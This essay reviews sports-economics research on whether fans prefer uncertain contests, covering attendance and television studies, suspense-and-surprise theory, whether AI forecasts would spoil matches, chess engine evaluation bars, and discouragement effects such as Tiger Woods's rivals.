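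Neale (1964), in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports*, pointed out that a champion boxer, unlike most firms, would not be glad to see his strongest rival close down. Joe Louis could earn nothing without an opponent, and the public would pay most to see him fight one who might win, such as Max Schmeling, who had knocked him out in 1936. Neale called this the Louis-Schmeling paradox and applied it to teams, which he said must pray "make us good, but not that good".

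Woodworth, Butler and Butler (2025), in *Outcome Uncertainty and Viewer Demand for Basic Cable Boxing*, analysed 103 American broadcasts from 2017 to 2021. They found no sign that closer bouts drew more viewers, although bout quality did affect the audience. Viewers may watch a champion fight a good opponent even if the two are not evenly matched.

### What a fan gets from a match

For decades the hypothesis had no model of the fan behind it. Coates, Humphreys and Zhou (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences, Loss Aversion, and Live Game Attendance*, supplied one, and Humphreys and Zhou (2014), in *The Louis-Schmelling Paradox and the League Standing Effect Reconsidered*, extended it. Call the home team's chance of winning p. Three parts of a fan's enjoyment depend on it:

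- **Home-win preference.** The fan gets h from seeing the home team win, so expects hp.
- **Taste for uncertainty.** The fan enjoys a close contest whoever wins. This is worth u × p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%.
- **Surprise.** A win brings extra pleasure of g(1 − p), which is larger when the win was unlikely. A defeat brings pain of lp, which is larger when a win was likely.

If the home team wins with probability p, the expected value of surprise to its fan is gp(1 − p) − lp(1 − p), where g is the weight the fan puts on pleasant surprises and l the weight on disappointments. For a loss-averse fan, l is larger than g, so this value is negative. If l is 2 and g is 1, it is −0.25 for an even match but only −0.09 for a match that the home team has a 90% chance of winning. Loss-averse fans therefore find an even match the most uncomfortable to attend.

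The three parts add up to

hp + kp(1 − p), where k = u − (l − g).

The taste for uncertainty and loss aversion have the same mathematical form and opposite signs, so their combined effect on attendance depends only on the difference between them, k. If k is greater than h, the preference for a home win, attendance peaks when the home team's chance of winning is ½ + h/2k. If k is less than −h, attendance is lowest when that chance is ½ − h/2|k|. For values of k in between, attendance rises with the home team's chance of winning. The table uses h = 0.1.

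| Taste for uncertainty minus loss aversion (k) | Attendance |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | highest when the home team has a 60% chance |
| 0 | rises steadily with the home team's chance |
| −0.5 | lowest when the home team has a 40% chance |

The outcome-uncertainty hypothesis, in the first row, requires spectators' taste for close contests to outweigh both their loss aversion and their wish to see the home team win. That is a demanding condition for committed home fans.

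### Twelve thousand baseball games

Humphreys and Zhou tested the model on 12,140 Major League Baseball games from 2006 to 2010. They took each home team's chance of winning, p, from betting odds and estimated how the logarithm of attendance changes with p and p², controlling for ticket prices, local population and the two teams playing. The coefficients were about −1.17 on p and +1.22 on p².

A negative first coefficient and a positive second one make a U-shape. Its lowest point is at a home-win chance of 1.17/(2 × 1.22) = 0.48, so attendance was lowest for almost even games. At a home-win chance of 0.8, the logarithm of attendance is 1.22 × (0.8 − 0.48)² ≈ 0.12 higher than at that point, so the crowd is about 13% larger.

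Few games are that uneven. The average home team had a 54% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so an 80% chance is more than three standard deviations above the average. At 62%, one standard deviation above the average, the predicted crowd is only about 2.5% larger than at the low point. The estimate for heavy favourites comes mostly from fitting a curve to games that were close to even.

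In the model, k is about −1.22, so loss aversion outweighs the taste for uncertainty. The regression can't measure either separately because it estimates only two coefficients and the model has three tastes. Fans might have no taste for uncertainty, or a strong one outweighed by loss aversion. Home-win preference is the sum of the two coefficients, about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When Humphreys and Zhou adjusted the win probabilities for team quality, it rose to about 0.14 and the U-shape remained.

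Most studies of this kind now use betting odds, which are already a public forecast, so they show how people react when everyone can see that a match is uneven. They don't test what would happen if a better forecaster found a clear favourite in a match that had looked even.

The model also assumes that fans expect what the odds imply, but many probably don't. *Good vibrations* (2025) reports that crowds in Europe's five biggest football leagues respond to a team's recent results even when those results misrepresent how well it has been playing. Fans who judge a team this way aren't using a bookmaker's forecast, or an AI's.

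### Do other studies agree?

*Contest Outcome Uncertainty and Fan Decisions* (Collins and Humphreys, 2022) is the most thorough review and collects more than 500 estimates from 97 papers. The results lean slightly towards loss aversion, but there is no consensus, and neither the sport nor the measure of uncertainty explains the disagreement. Much of the evidence comes from simple regressions, which are poor at separating cause from coincidence.

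An older review, by the economist Stefan Szymanski in 2003, found more support for the hypothesis. Of the 22 studies it covered, ten clearly supported the hypothesis, seven supported it weakly and five contradicted it. Some early baseball studies found that attendance peaked when the home team had a 60–70% chance of winning, rather than when the teams were evenly matched. That fits a model in which fans like both close games and home wins.

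The evidence on crowds is clearer in English football. Buraimo and Simmons (2008), in *Do Sports Fans Really Value Uncertainty of Outcome?*, studied 2,120 Premier League matches from 2000 to 2006. They found coefficients of −0.653 on p, the probability of a home win, and +0.939 on p², so predicted attendance was lowest when the home side had a 35% chance of winning. About 27% of matches were likely to end in a draw, so two equal sides would each have had about a 36% chance. As in baseball, the most even matches were the least attractive. Raising uncertainty by one standard deviation cut the predicted crowd by 984 people, or about 3%.

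However, 58% of those matches were effectively sold out, so Buraimo and Simmons had to use a statistical method to estimate how many more people would have come if there had been room. Buraimo and Forrest (2025), in *Big Games*, no longer trust this method where full stadiums are normal, because fans there buy season tickets to be sure of seeing the big matches, then use them for matches they would never have paid to see separately. Buraimo and Forrest therefore left out the top English and German leagues and studied 15,021 matches played between 2010 and 2023 in the top leagues of France, Italy and Spain and the English second tier.

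They found a U-shaped attendance curve in all four leagues. The table uses the published coefficients to show how much higher predicted attendance is for an outsider and for a strong favourite than at the low point of each curve.

| Matches | Home-win chance with the lowest attendance | Extra attendance at a 20% chance | Extra attendance at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, 2006–10 | 48% | 10% | 13% |
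| English Premier League, 2000–06 | 35% | 2% | 21% |
| English second tier, 2010–23 | 45% | 2% | 5% |
| Italy, 2010–23 | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Spain, 2010–23 | 60% | 5% | 1% |
| France, 2010–23 | 74% | 29% | 0.4% |

### Television viewers

Television audiences are probably a better test than stadium attendance. Broadcasts can't sell out, and they reach many neutrals and away fans, while stadium crowds are mostly home fans. Television also matters more to the top clubs. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) note in *Armchair Fans* that the Premier League's broadcasting income in 2018–19 was almost exactly four times its match-day income.

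The earliest study, *Outcome uncertainty and the couch potato audience*, found that television viewers preferred closer Premier League matches between 1993 and 2002, though the effect was small. Cox (2018), in *Spectator Demand, Uncertainty of Results, and Public Interest*, compared stadium crowds with television viewers for the same league and found that crowds preferred more certain matches while viewers preferred less certain ones. A rule that made teams more equal could therefore please viewers but put off people who buy tickets.

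The evidence on television audiences is mixed. *Uncertainty of Outcome or Star Quality?* (Buraimo and Simmons, 2015) examined eight Premier League seasons and found that uncertainty did not have the expected effect on audiences. But across 571 Premier League matches, German viewers preferred closer ones. Audiences for Spanish league matches followed a U-shape, and Champions League audiences in six countries did not respond to uncertainty in the expected direction.

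Some of the disagreement may come from poor measurement. *Armchair Fans* criticises earlier work for using the average audience of a whole programme, including the discussion afterwards, which draws fewer viewers than the match. In its data, the discussion after weekend matches lasted 25 minutes on average but once ran for 79, and a longer discussion would make the match seem less popular. Television viewers most likely care more about a close match than crowds do, but not by enough for the difference to show up reliably. Minute-by-minute data on American basketball are consistent with this, as the effects are modest and appear mainly near the end of games (Solow, Reilly and von Allmen, 2024, *Within-game uncertainty of outcome and the demand for professional basketball on television*).

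### Good opponents and close matches

The French figures in the table are hard to believe as a description of what fans want. In the model, the low point must be below 50% if fans like home wins at all, so a low point of 74% would mean that French fans would rather see their team lose.

A better explanation is that a home team is unlikely to win when the visitors are very good, and people will pay to see them. Suppose a mid-table club can count on 20,000 spectators and attracts 1,000 more for every ten percentage points of its win probability. Suppose also that its fans don't care about uncertainty or surprise, but like to see stars.

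| Visitors | Chance of a home win | Extra fans hoping for a win | Extra fans coming for the stars | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions | 20% | 2,000 | 9,000 | 31,000 |
| An equal side | 50% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| Bottom club | 80% | 8,000 | 0 | 28,000 |

Attendance forms a U-shape when plotted against win probability, which a researcher who looked only at win probabilities could mistake for loss aversion. Buraimo and Forrest recognise this problem and draw no conclusion about uncertainty from the curves. They left the visitors' strength out of their model because it is so closely related to win probability. For Italy and Spain, they did control for visits from the most famous clubs, which raised attendance by 19–31%. They did not do so for France, where Paris Saint-Germain won eight of the eleven titles in the data, and that may be why the low point of the French curve is so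 far to the right.

Researchers could control for the quality of both teams, as Humphreys and Zhou did by accounting for which teams were playing, but the odds then vary only with things like injuries, form and, in baseball, who is pitching. Many fans buy their tickets before they know these things. *Uncertainty of Outcome Hypothesis* (2023) concludes from a theoretical model that studies should either control for team quality or add a p³ term, which lets the curve bend twice.

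A curve with only p and p² can bend only once, so it can have a peak or a low point, but not both. Van der Burg (2023), in *Competitive balance and demand for European men's football*, argues that the true curve may have two peaks. As the home team's chances improve, crowds might grow when a hopeless match becomes a possible upset, shrink as the visitors become less glamorous, grow again as a home win becomes likely, and shrink once it is nearly certain. If so, a study could find a U-shape in the middle and miss a fall in demand at the extremes. Van der Burg adds that almost all the data predate 2019, and that European football has become more unequal over the decades. This argument is mostly about what the studies haven't ruled out, so it needs evidence from very one-sided matches.

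Women's football has many matches with a clear favourite. *Outcome uncertainty and the demand for women's football* (Buraimo, Farnell and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,875 top-league matches in England, France and Germany up to 2024. The home team's chance of winning had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, against 15 in the men's Premier League study. Sell-outs were rare, since the average stadium was less than a quarter full.

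In England and France, the home team's chances of winning made no clear difference to attendance. When Buraimo and colleagues let the slope differ between five ranges of probability, the only clear effect in Germany was below 20%. They estimated that a home team with a 20% chance drew roughly 40% more fans than one with almost no chance, and that anything above 20% made little further difference. That gives some support to van der Burg's idea that hopeless matches put fans off, but only in one league and only when the home team was the hopeless one. The usual curve for Germany peaked at 62%, which seemed to support the hypothesis, but attendance didn't clearly fall when the home team was a heavy favourite.

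### Matches and seasons

Fans may care more about uncertainty over the season than about uncertainty over a single match. If a club needs a win on the last day to take the title, its fans will turn up even when it is playing the bottom side.

Buraimo and Forrest measure this with match significance, the difference between a club's chance of a prize if it wins the match and its chance if it loses. If a club would have a 40% chance of the title after a win and 30% after a defeat, the match has a significance of ten percentage points. They calculated these chances by simulating the rest of the season 10,000 times.

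Twelve estimates across the four leagues show how attendance changes with the home club's title chances, its chances of reaching the Champions League or promotion, and its risk of relegation. Eleven were positive, and ten of those were statistically significant at the 5% level. The effects are modest: ten points of title significance raised the expected crowd by about 5% in Italy, and ten points of promotion play-off significance raised it by about 2% in England.

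Van der Burg counts 13 recent studies of men's football, and in 11 of them, uncertainty about at least a significant share of the end-of-season prizes raised demand. A 2003 review had already found much stronger evidence that demand rises with uncertainty about the season than with uncertainty about a single match. The evidence from women's football is less clear. In France and Germany, matches that mattered to the visitors' title hopes drew bigger crowds, but the home team's title hopes made no difference.

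Surveys of fans may reflect the same thing. Van der Burg describes two surveys of about 3,000 Germans each, in which people were keener to watch matches they considered suspenseful. Their estimates of how close a match would be agreed well with the odds, but their sense of suspense was distinct from expected closeness, and the researchers suspected that it came partly from the state of the season.

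If a public forecast can drive spectators away, it is more likely to do so by showing in January who will win the title than by predicting Saturday's winner. Nobody has tested this directly. In Italy, 17.5% of the matches that Buraimo and Forrest studied could no longer affect any prize for either club, compared with 4–7% in the other three leagues. A very accurate forecast would make more matches look irrelevant, and earlier in the season, though fans may not give up on a club just because it has a 2% chance.

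Seasons also create a conflict between clubs and their league. In the baseball estimates, the average crowd would be 0.4% above the low point of the curve if every home team had a 54% chance of winning, and about 5.5% above it if half had a 74% chance and the other half 34%. Taken at face value, these single-match estimates suggest that even the league as a whole would sell more tickets if its teams were unequal. This calculation extends the curve beyond most of the data and ignores how years of losing would affect support for the weaker clubs, but it shows why the case for balance has to rest on the season as a whole rather than on single matches.

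Humphreys and Zhou compare an open league season to a public good. All clubs benefit from it, but each would rather be strong enough to win most of its home games, so none has much reason to limit its own strength. European football has become less open, as this would predict. Between 1946 and 1971, 48 different clubs won the top division in England, Italy, Spain, Germany or France. In the 25 seasons up to 2022, only 31 did.

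Neale expected a close and changeable league table to work as free advertising for every match. Humphreys and Zhou tested this in baseball by measuring how many places teams gained or lost each day and how tightly the teams were bunched, and found no increase in attendance. Their measures may have been too crude, since two teams swapping places in April changes little about who will finish first. Baseball fans also may not follow the table closely over a season of 162 games.

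A league can keep the season open without making its teams equal by offering more prizes. The English second tier did this when it introduced play-offs for the last promotion place, so that a club in eighth still has something to play for in April. Buraimo and Forrest warn that a league can take this too far. If every club qualified for the play-offs, many of the earlier matches would no longer matter.

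## Does a good forecast spoil a contest before it is played?

Attendance studies compare even matches with uneven ones, but an AI forecaster changes only what viewers know about a match. The same match may be less fun for someone who knows how it will probably end.

Applying the attendance results to forecasts gives strange answers. Suppose 100 baseball games all look even, and a forecaster then works out that the home team has a 90% chance of winning 50 of them and a 10% chance of winning each of the others. The curve that Humphreys and Zhou fitted to baseball attendance implies that publishing those forecasts would raise average attendance by about 22%. It is hard to believe that more fans would come because they had learned which games would be one-sided. The games used to fit the curve differed in more than their odds.

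### How much of the match does a forecast use up?

*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) offers a theory of the entertainment viewers get from learning a result they can't affect. A viewer starts with a belief, such as a 50% chance that the local team will win, and revises it during the match. Suspense is greater when that belief is likely to change a lot in the next moment. Surprise is how far it has just changed. A penalty in the 89th minute of a level match creates suspense before the kick, while a goal from the halfway line creates surprise with little suspense beforehand.

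In the theory's standard version, suspense is the standard deviation of the viewer's next belief, and surprise is the distance between the previous belief and the current one.

A viewer who revises sensibly can expect their belief about who will win to move only a limited amount during a contest. If a team starts with probability p of winning, the squared changes in the viewer's belief that it will win have an expected total of p(1 − p), as do the squared price changes of a prediction market contract on that team. Sensible revisions, like price changes, are unpredictable, so their variances add up to the variance of the result, counted as 1 if the team wins and 0 otherwise. Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance", but their figure is twice as large because they add up the movements in both teams' chances.

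If a viewer thinks a match is even, the expected sum of squared changes in their belief about who will win is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they then read and accept a forecast that gives one side 90%, only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is left for the match itself, so 64% of the movement has happened before the start. The forecast accounts for the other 0.16, because it moved their belief by 0.4 and 0.4² = 0.16.

In a hypothetical best-of-three match, one of the two players is injured. The healthy player has an 80% chance of winning each game, but the public doesn't know which player is injured, so the match looks even. A forecaster spots a limp in practice footage and gives the healthy player an 89.6% chance of winning the match.

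| When the viewer's belief moves | Expected squared movement without the forecast | Expected squared movement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the forecast | 0 | 0.157 |
| First game | 0.116 | 0.016 |
| Second game | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| Third game, if there is one | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both viewers watch the same match, but suspense added up over the games averages 0.73 for the viewer without the forecast and 0.38 for the viewer with it, a fall of about half. Suspense falls by less than the squared movements do because it is a standard deviation. Even if the organisers could release information in the most suspenseful way possible, moving the forecast from 50% to 90% would reduce suspense by 40%, because maximum suspense grows with the square root of the expected total of squared movements.

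The forecast makes an upset more surprising. If the injured player wins the first two games, the viewer who read the forecast raises their estimate of that player's chance of winning the match by 0.896, compared with 0.5 for the viewer who didn't. But that upset happens only one time in 25, and on average the forecast cuts surprise by more than half.

Waiting for a forecast could also be suspenseful, as waiting for a cup draw is. If that wait is counted, the forecast reader's total suspense is 0.78, slightly more than the other viewer's 0.73. The gain means little, because totals in this theory rise whenever the same information arrives in more stages, a feature Ely and colleagues call unappealing. The broadcaster would still be worse off, because much of the suspense would come before the broadcast began.

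Forecasts this strong should be rare for a match that looks even. A forecast that moves belief from 50% to 60% uses up 4% of the budget and lowers the maximum suspense by 2%. For a move from 50% to 70%, the figures are 16% and 8%. By this theory, most viewers of most matches would hardly notice the suspense they lost to better forecasts.

### Do audiences follow suspense?

The definition seems to describe something people feel. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) describes a laboratory game based on blackjack that could produce different patterns of suspense, and the formula explained the players' responses well. It is harder to tell whether suspense changes what people choose to watch. Economists have tried to find out by matching records of play with audience figures.

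*Unscripted Drama* (Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) did this for close to 50,000 minutes of televised Premier League football. Suspense and surprise both drew viewers, as did what the paper calls shock, the gap between the teams' current chances and their chances before kick-off. All three still mattered when the model included a standard measure of outcome uncertainty. According to *Entertainment Demand from Expectations* (Kaplan and Zorrilla, 2022), the effect was small, with a one-standard-deviation rise in both suspense and surprise adding 1.2% to the audience.

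A public forecast should make shock more common in some matches, because shock depends on what viewers expected. If everyone has read that the visitors have a 10% chance of winning, it would be a shock to see them go two goals up.

Kaplan and Zorrilla studied two seasons of American professional basketball, using television ratings for each 15-minute interval. Viewing rose by 2.5–2.9% when suspense was one standard deviation higher, and surprise made no difference. A lead that was one point narrower had no effect in the first half of a game, but added 0.6% to the audience in the third quarter and 1.2% in the fourth. Solow and colleagues also found that closeness mattered mainly near the end. Kaplan and Zorrilla estimate that in the last minutes, suspense alone gives a game with a margin of two points or fewer an audience about 15–17% larger than one with a margin of 14 or more.

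They also found that a forecast can give viewers something new to follow. American bookmakers publish a point spread, roughly the margin by which they expect the favourite to win, and many people bet on whether the favourite will beat it. Audiences shrank as the actual margin moved away from the spread. In the final quarter, a gap of 9.3 points (one standard deviation) was associated with a 6–7% smaller audience. Some of those viewers presumably had money on the game, but the result suggests that a lopsided game can still give people a fairly even contest to follow, such as whether the favourite will beat the spread.

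The best evidence that suspense itself keeps people watching comes from video games. Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022), in *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, followed 1.47 million viewers of 104 professional games of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, on the streaming site Twitch. They used about 95,000 other games to calculate each team's chance of winning at every score. When a round had one standard deviation more suspense, viewers were 0.27 percentage points less likely to leave. Surprise had no detectable effect. Suspense had no effect on whether people joined a stream, a decision they made before they could see the score. If publicity or gossip had been keeping viewers, it should have attracted new ones too.

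The effect adds up over a long game. Simonov and colleagues estimate that by the thirtieth and last round, the audience had grown by 101% since the start in the most suspenseful game and by 79% in the least suspenseful game of the same length.

People already inside a stadium also respond to suspense and surprise. *Celebration Beats Frustration*, by Fischer, Nagel and colleagues, examined beer sales for every minute of 98 home matches of the German club VfB Stuttgart. Sales rose after surprises and mostly fell when suspense was high, perhaps because fans didn't want to miss the action while queuing.

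### A clear favourite can still be gripping

Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025), in *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*, measured suspense and surprise in 25,389 men's matches from the top leagues of England, Germany, Spain, Italy and France between 2010 and 2024. They used betting odds to estimate how often each team should score, simulated the rest of every match 100,000 times for each minute, and added up suspense and surprise over the 90 minutes.

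The gap between the teams' chances before kick-off correlated at −0.39 with suspense and −0.18 with surprise, so it accounts for about 15% of the variation in suspense and 3% in surprise. Football has so few goals that a heavy favourite is often still level after an hour, and the match is then tense whatever the pre-match odds were.

Flepp and colleagues also analysed audience figures for 790 televised English matches. A 1% increase in suspense was associated with a 0.042% larger audience, and a 1% increase in surprise with a 0.050% larger one. When they put both measures in the same model, only surprise remained statistically significant. Outcome uncertainty before kick-off had no measurable effect. Suspense in Manchester City's matches fell by about 3.9% a season as the club won seven titles, but they see no sign that this has reduced interest, possibly because people like watching good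 players.

In the injured-player example, the forecast halved suspense. Based on these figures, if football audiences responded to that drop as they did to differences in suspense between matches, they would shrink by about 3%. This rough estimate extrapolates from a correlation. It may be too low, because it leaves out people who read the forecast and never turn on the television, or too high, because few forecasts would halve suspense.

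A deeper problem with using any of these studies is that they measure how audiences react when the score changes, while viewers' knowledge before the start stays the same. Their suspense figures assume a viewer who believes a particular set of probabilities, taken from bookmakers, a statistical model or past results. A better forecaster would produce different figures for the same match.

Simonov and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of changing what people know, though only in a simulation. They estimated that total viewing on Twitch would rise by 1.3% if people could see the current score when choosing a stream, because they could tell which games were exciting before joining. Forecasts might similarly move football viewers on a Saturday from a match with a 95% favourite to one with a less certain result. Some broadcasters would lose viewers to others, but the total audience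 might grow.

### Would people look?

A forecast can spoil a match only for people who see it, and many would rather not know. *No Spoilers! Most People Don’t Want to Know Their Future*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes surveys of more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain. Depending on the question, 40–77% of people preferred not to find out about a pleasant event in advance. The 77% figure came from Germans asked to imagine watching a recorded World Cup match when a friend who knew the result came in. People were also more reluctant to know about events that were closer in time.

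These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the friend knew the result for certain. A 60% forecast gives away far less, so fewer people might bother to avoid it. It is also harder to avoid than a friend's spoiler, because the odds appear in commentary, group chats and half-time adverts.

People may be wrong about how much they would mind knowing the result in advance. Ely and colleagues argue that spoilers are bad because revealing everything at once leaves the least possible suspense and surprise. The evidence from experiments on stories is less clear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Spoiler Alert* reports three experiments by Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld with 12 short stories, in which knowing the ending seemed to increase readers' enjoyment, even of mysteries. Ely and colleagues reply that this happened only when the experimenters announced the spoiler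 instead of working it into the text, so readers may have guessed what answer the experimenters wanted.

Later work found that the effect of spoilers depends on the reader. According to *Spoiler alert* (2015), a summary of experiments by Johnson and Rosenbaum, people who don't much enjoy deep thinking preferred spoiled stories because the plot was easier to follow, while people who seek strong emotions preferred unspoiled ones. Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe (2024) still describe the research as divided.

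Firstpost's *Spoiler alert!* (2025) adds that people tend to overestimate how much a spoiler will reduce their enjoyment. If the same is true of sport, a forecast could shrink the audience without making the match less enjoyable, because fans decide whether to watch before they know how much they will like it.

A story is also easier to spoil than a live match. The novelist has already chosen the murderer, so a friend who has read the book can reveal the answer with certainty. Nobody knows the result of a match until it has been played, unless somebody has fixed it.

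### Chess with the answers on screen

Chess seems to offer a test. Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and broadcasters use them to judge every move for the audience. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes the official broadcast of the 2026 title match in Geneva, which shows AI predictions of the next move and estimates of each player's winning chances. People still watch, but that may not be enough to show that forecasts don't spoil contests.

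However, chess engines mostly evaluate how good a position would be with near-perfect play from both sides, and humans don't play that well. A player with a winning position and two minutes left on the clock can still lose. Estimates of winning chances are closer to an AI forecast, but ChessBase gives no audience figures that would show their effect.

Showing a chess engine's evaluation probably adds suspense for many viewers. ESSEC's *Engaging fans in “boring” sports* points out that an ordinary viewer can't follow everything happening on the board, and MIT Media Lab's *DeepView* describes most of the drama as visible only to experts. Without help, a novice may have no reason to change their mind about who is winning until somebody resigns, whereas an on-screen evaluation can change it throughout the game.

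The evaluation bar may take something away from stronger players who watch. In *The evaluation bar in the Speed Chess Championship streams*, a post on Chess.com, Hyperr complained of glancing at the bar after every move instead of getting a feel for the position. Another post there, *The case against using computer chess engines during games on stream*, argues that the bar removes suspense and makes the commentators seem pointless. Both writers cared enough to post, so they may not be typical viewers, and they were still watching.

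The growth of chess audiences is also weak evidence, because other things changed at the same time. Prospect's *How content creation took over chess* describes a boom in online personalities, including Levy Rozman, who has more than five million YouTube subscribers. Chess shows that a contest can keep an audience while a superhuman engine evaluates every move. To tell whether the engine makes that audience larger or smaller, we would need to compare similar broadcasts that differ only in whether they show it.

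### The experiment nobody has run

No study has given one audience a more accurate forecast than another and compared how many people watched. *Modeling dynamics of suspense and surprise*, by Li, Bramley and Gureckis, comes closest. Its participants watched recordings of real volleyball matches after background information had shaped their beliefs about the teams. Like an AI forecast, this information changed what viewers knew without changing the match. But the experiment concerns how viewers felt, and they hadn't chosen to watch volleyball over something else.

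A streaming service could run the missing experiment. It would choose matches where a good AI forecaster disagrees with the bookmakers, show the forecast to a random half of its subscribers before kick-off, and record who watches and for how long. If 20% of subscribers normally watch and the forecast cuts that by 3%, to 19.4%, the service would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Large services have millions of subscribers. It would be harder to find enough matches where the forecaster has information that the odds don't reflect, and to keep the forecast from reaching the other half of the subscribers.

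## Do contestants try less, or settle, when they can see who will win?

Players who see a forecast may change how hard they try. If both teams in the cup final believe that the local team has a 95% chance of winning, its opponents may save their energy for next week, and the local team may not need to run much either. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

Economists usually study this question with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two rivals put in effort they can't get back, and each side's chance of winning is its effort times its ability, divided by the total of effort times ability for both sides. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units of effort. If the rivals are equally able, each puts in 25 units. One more unit would raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, which is worth about one unit, the same as the extra effort.

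If one rival is nine times as able as the other, each spends only 9, and the stronger one wins 90% of the time. Another unit of effort again adds about one percentage point to either player's chance of winning. In general, if the favourite's chance is p, each side spends a share p(1 − p) of the prize. This is the same expression that measured outcome uncertainty in the Brier score.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Each side spends | Favourite's expected gain | Underdog's expected gain |
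|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 90.25 | 0.25 |

In this model, effort falls when contestants are unevenly matched, but a forecast of who will win doesn't reduce it further. Suppose one player is nine times as able as the other and nobody knows which. Each puts their chances at 50%, but spends 9 rather than the 25 they would spend if they were equally able. If both spend the same amount e, another unit of effort adds 9/e to a player's expected winnings whether that player is the strong one or the weak one, so learning which they are doesn't change how much they spend. A forecast that moves the odds from 50% to 90% therefore leaves effort at 9, as does one that is right only 70% of the time.

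A forecast can still move effort from one contest to another. Suppose half of all contests are even, the other half are nine to one, and the players can't tell which kind they are in. Each player spends 17. With a forecast, each spends 25 in the even contests and 9 in the others, which still averages 17. *Information in Tullock contests* reports that better information about the value of the prize also leaves expected effort unchanged, if both players have the same information and costs rise in proportion to effort.

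### When knowing the score changes effort

Effort often gets harder the more of it someone has already put in, so the tenth hour of training in a day is harder than the first. *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) shows why this matters with a model of two workers who compete for a promotion over two periods. Each period's score is effort plus luck, and only the manager sees the scores. Halfway through, the manager can reveal the gap between the workers or withhold it. If the manager reveals a small gap, both work hard because extra effort could decide the promotion. If the manager reveals a large gap, both ease off. If the manager withholds the gap, their effort falls somewhere in between.

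A worker adds effort until the expected gain from the next unit no longer outweighs the strain of supplying it. Suppose the next unit is worth 9 in a close race and 1 in a runaway one, and the two are equally likely. A worker who doesn't know which kind of race it is expects the unit to be worth 5.

| Cost of the next unit, at effort e | Effort if told "close" | Effort if told "runaway" | Average with feedback | Effort without feedback |
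|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| e² | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| √e | 81 | 1 | 41 | 25 |

In the second row, the difficulty of each further unit of effort rises faster and faster, so workers can't add much in a close race to make up for what they lose in a runaway one. Aoyagi proves that in such cases workers put in the most effort when they aren't told who is ahead. Full disclosure is best when the difficulty rises ever more slowly, as in the third row, but few people know which row describes their own job or sport.

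Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, reached the same answer for workers whose ability adds a fixed amount to their score. If ability multiplies effort instead, workers also learn from the feedback how productive they are. Those who are ahead conclude that their effort counts for more and work harder, while those who are behind work less, and this sorting raises expected output. Workers also try harder before the feedback, because each wants to look able. But a large gap between two workers still makes both try less.

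Contests also differ in how one side's effort affects the other's. In a patent race with strong protection, the leading firm's extra spending makes the trailing firm's research less useful. If ideas leak easily, the same spending helps the trailing firm. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) finds that someone who wants the most effort from contestants should withhold information about their costs in the first kind of contest and disclose everything in the second. Tullock's formula always gives the first kind, so results derived from it may not apply to contests where the leader's effort helps the trailing side.

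The discouragement effect is less robust than its popularity suggests. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) found that among the commonly used models, only Tullock's contest and its equivalents show the usual pattern, in which the underdog and the favourite both reduce their effort. In another example, the favourite's extra effort more than makes up for the underdog's reduced effort.

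The answer can also depend on what "more uneven" means. In Tullock's model, two equally able people who each value a prize at 100 spend a total of 50 trying to win it. If one of them comes to value it at 300, the total rises to 75. If their valuations instead move to 150 and 50, it falls to 37.5. Both changes make the contest more uneven, but only the second leaves their average valuation unchanged.

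### Tiger Woods's rivals

The best-known evidence comes from golf. Between 1999 and 2006 Tiger Woods was far better than anyone else on the American men's tour, but he skipped many tournaments. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compared how the same golfers scored on the same courses with and without him. Golfers in the top 20 took about 0.6 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, and about 1.4 more over the whole tournament.

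Brown attributed this to rivals practising and concentrating less when they expected to lose. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), an early version of the study found that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, that golfers with little hope of winning anyway were unaffected, and that rivals had not simply taken more risks. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's estimate that Woods won $54.5 million in prize money over the period and would have won $48.4 million if everyone had played as usual.

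Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman challenged the finding in 2014. They pointed out that Brown's sample left out some tournaments and that the result weakened when they put them back. They also objected to the way Brown calculated the margin of error, which treated golfers in the same tournament as separate pieces of evidence. If the greens happen to be fast in a week when Woods plays, everybody's score gets worse together, and a hundred bad rounds then say little more about Woods than one does. (Brown had reported that other ways of handling this gave similar results.)

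In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) rebuilt the data and allowed for both objections. They estimated that top golfers scored 0.68 strokes worse in the first round (standard error 0.35), which is only just distinguishable from chance. Over the whole tournament, the estimate was 1.09 strokes worse (standard error 1.03). The true tournament effect could be anywhere from about one stroke better to three strokes worse, which fits both Brown's estimate and no effect.

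The golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn dominated their sports at least as thoroughly, but their leading rivals did not perform clearly worse when these stars took part. Some weaker male skiers were more likely to finish the course when Maier was racing.

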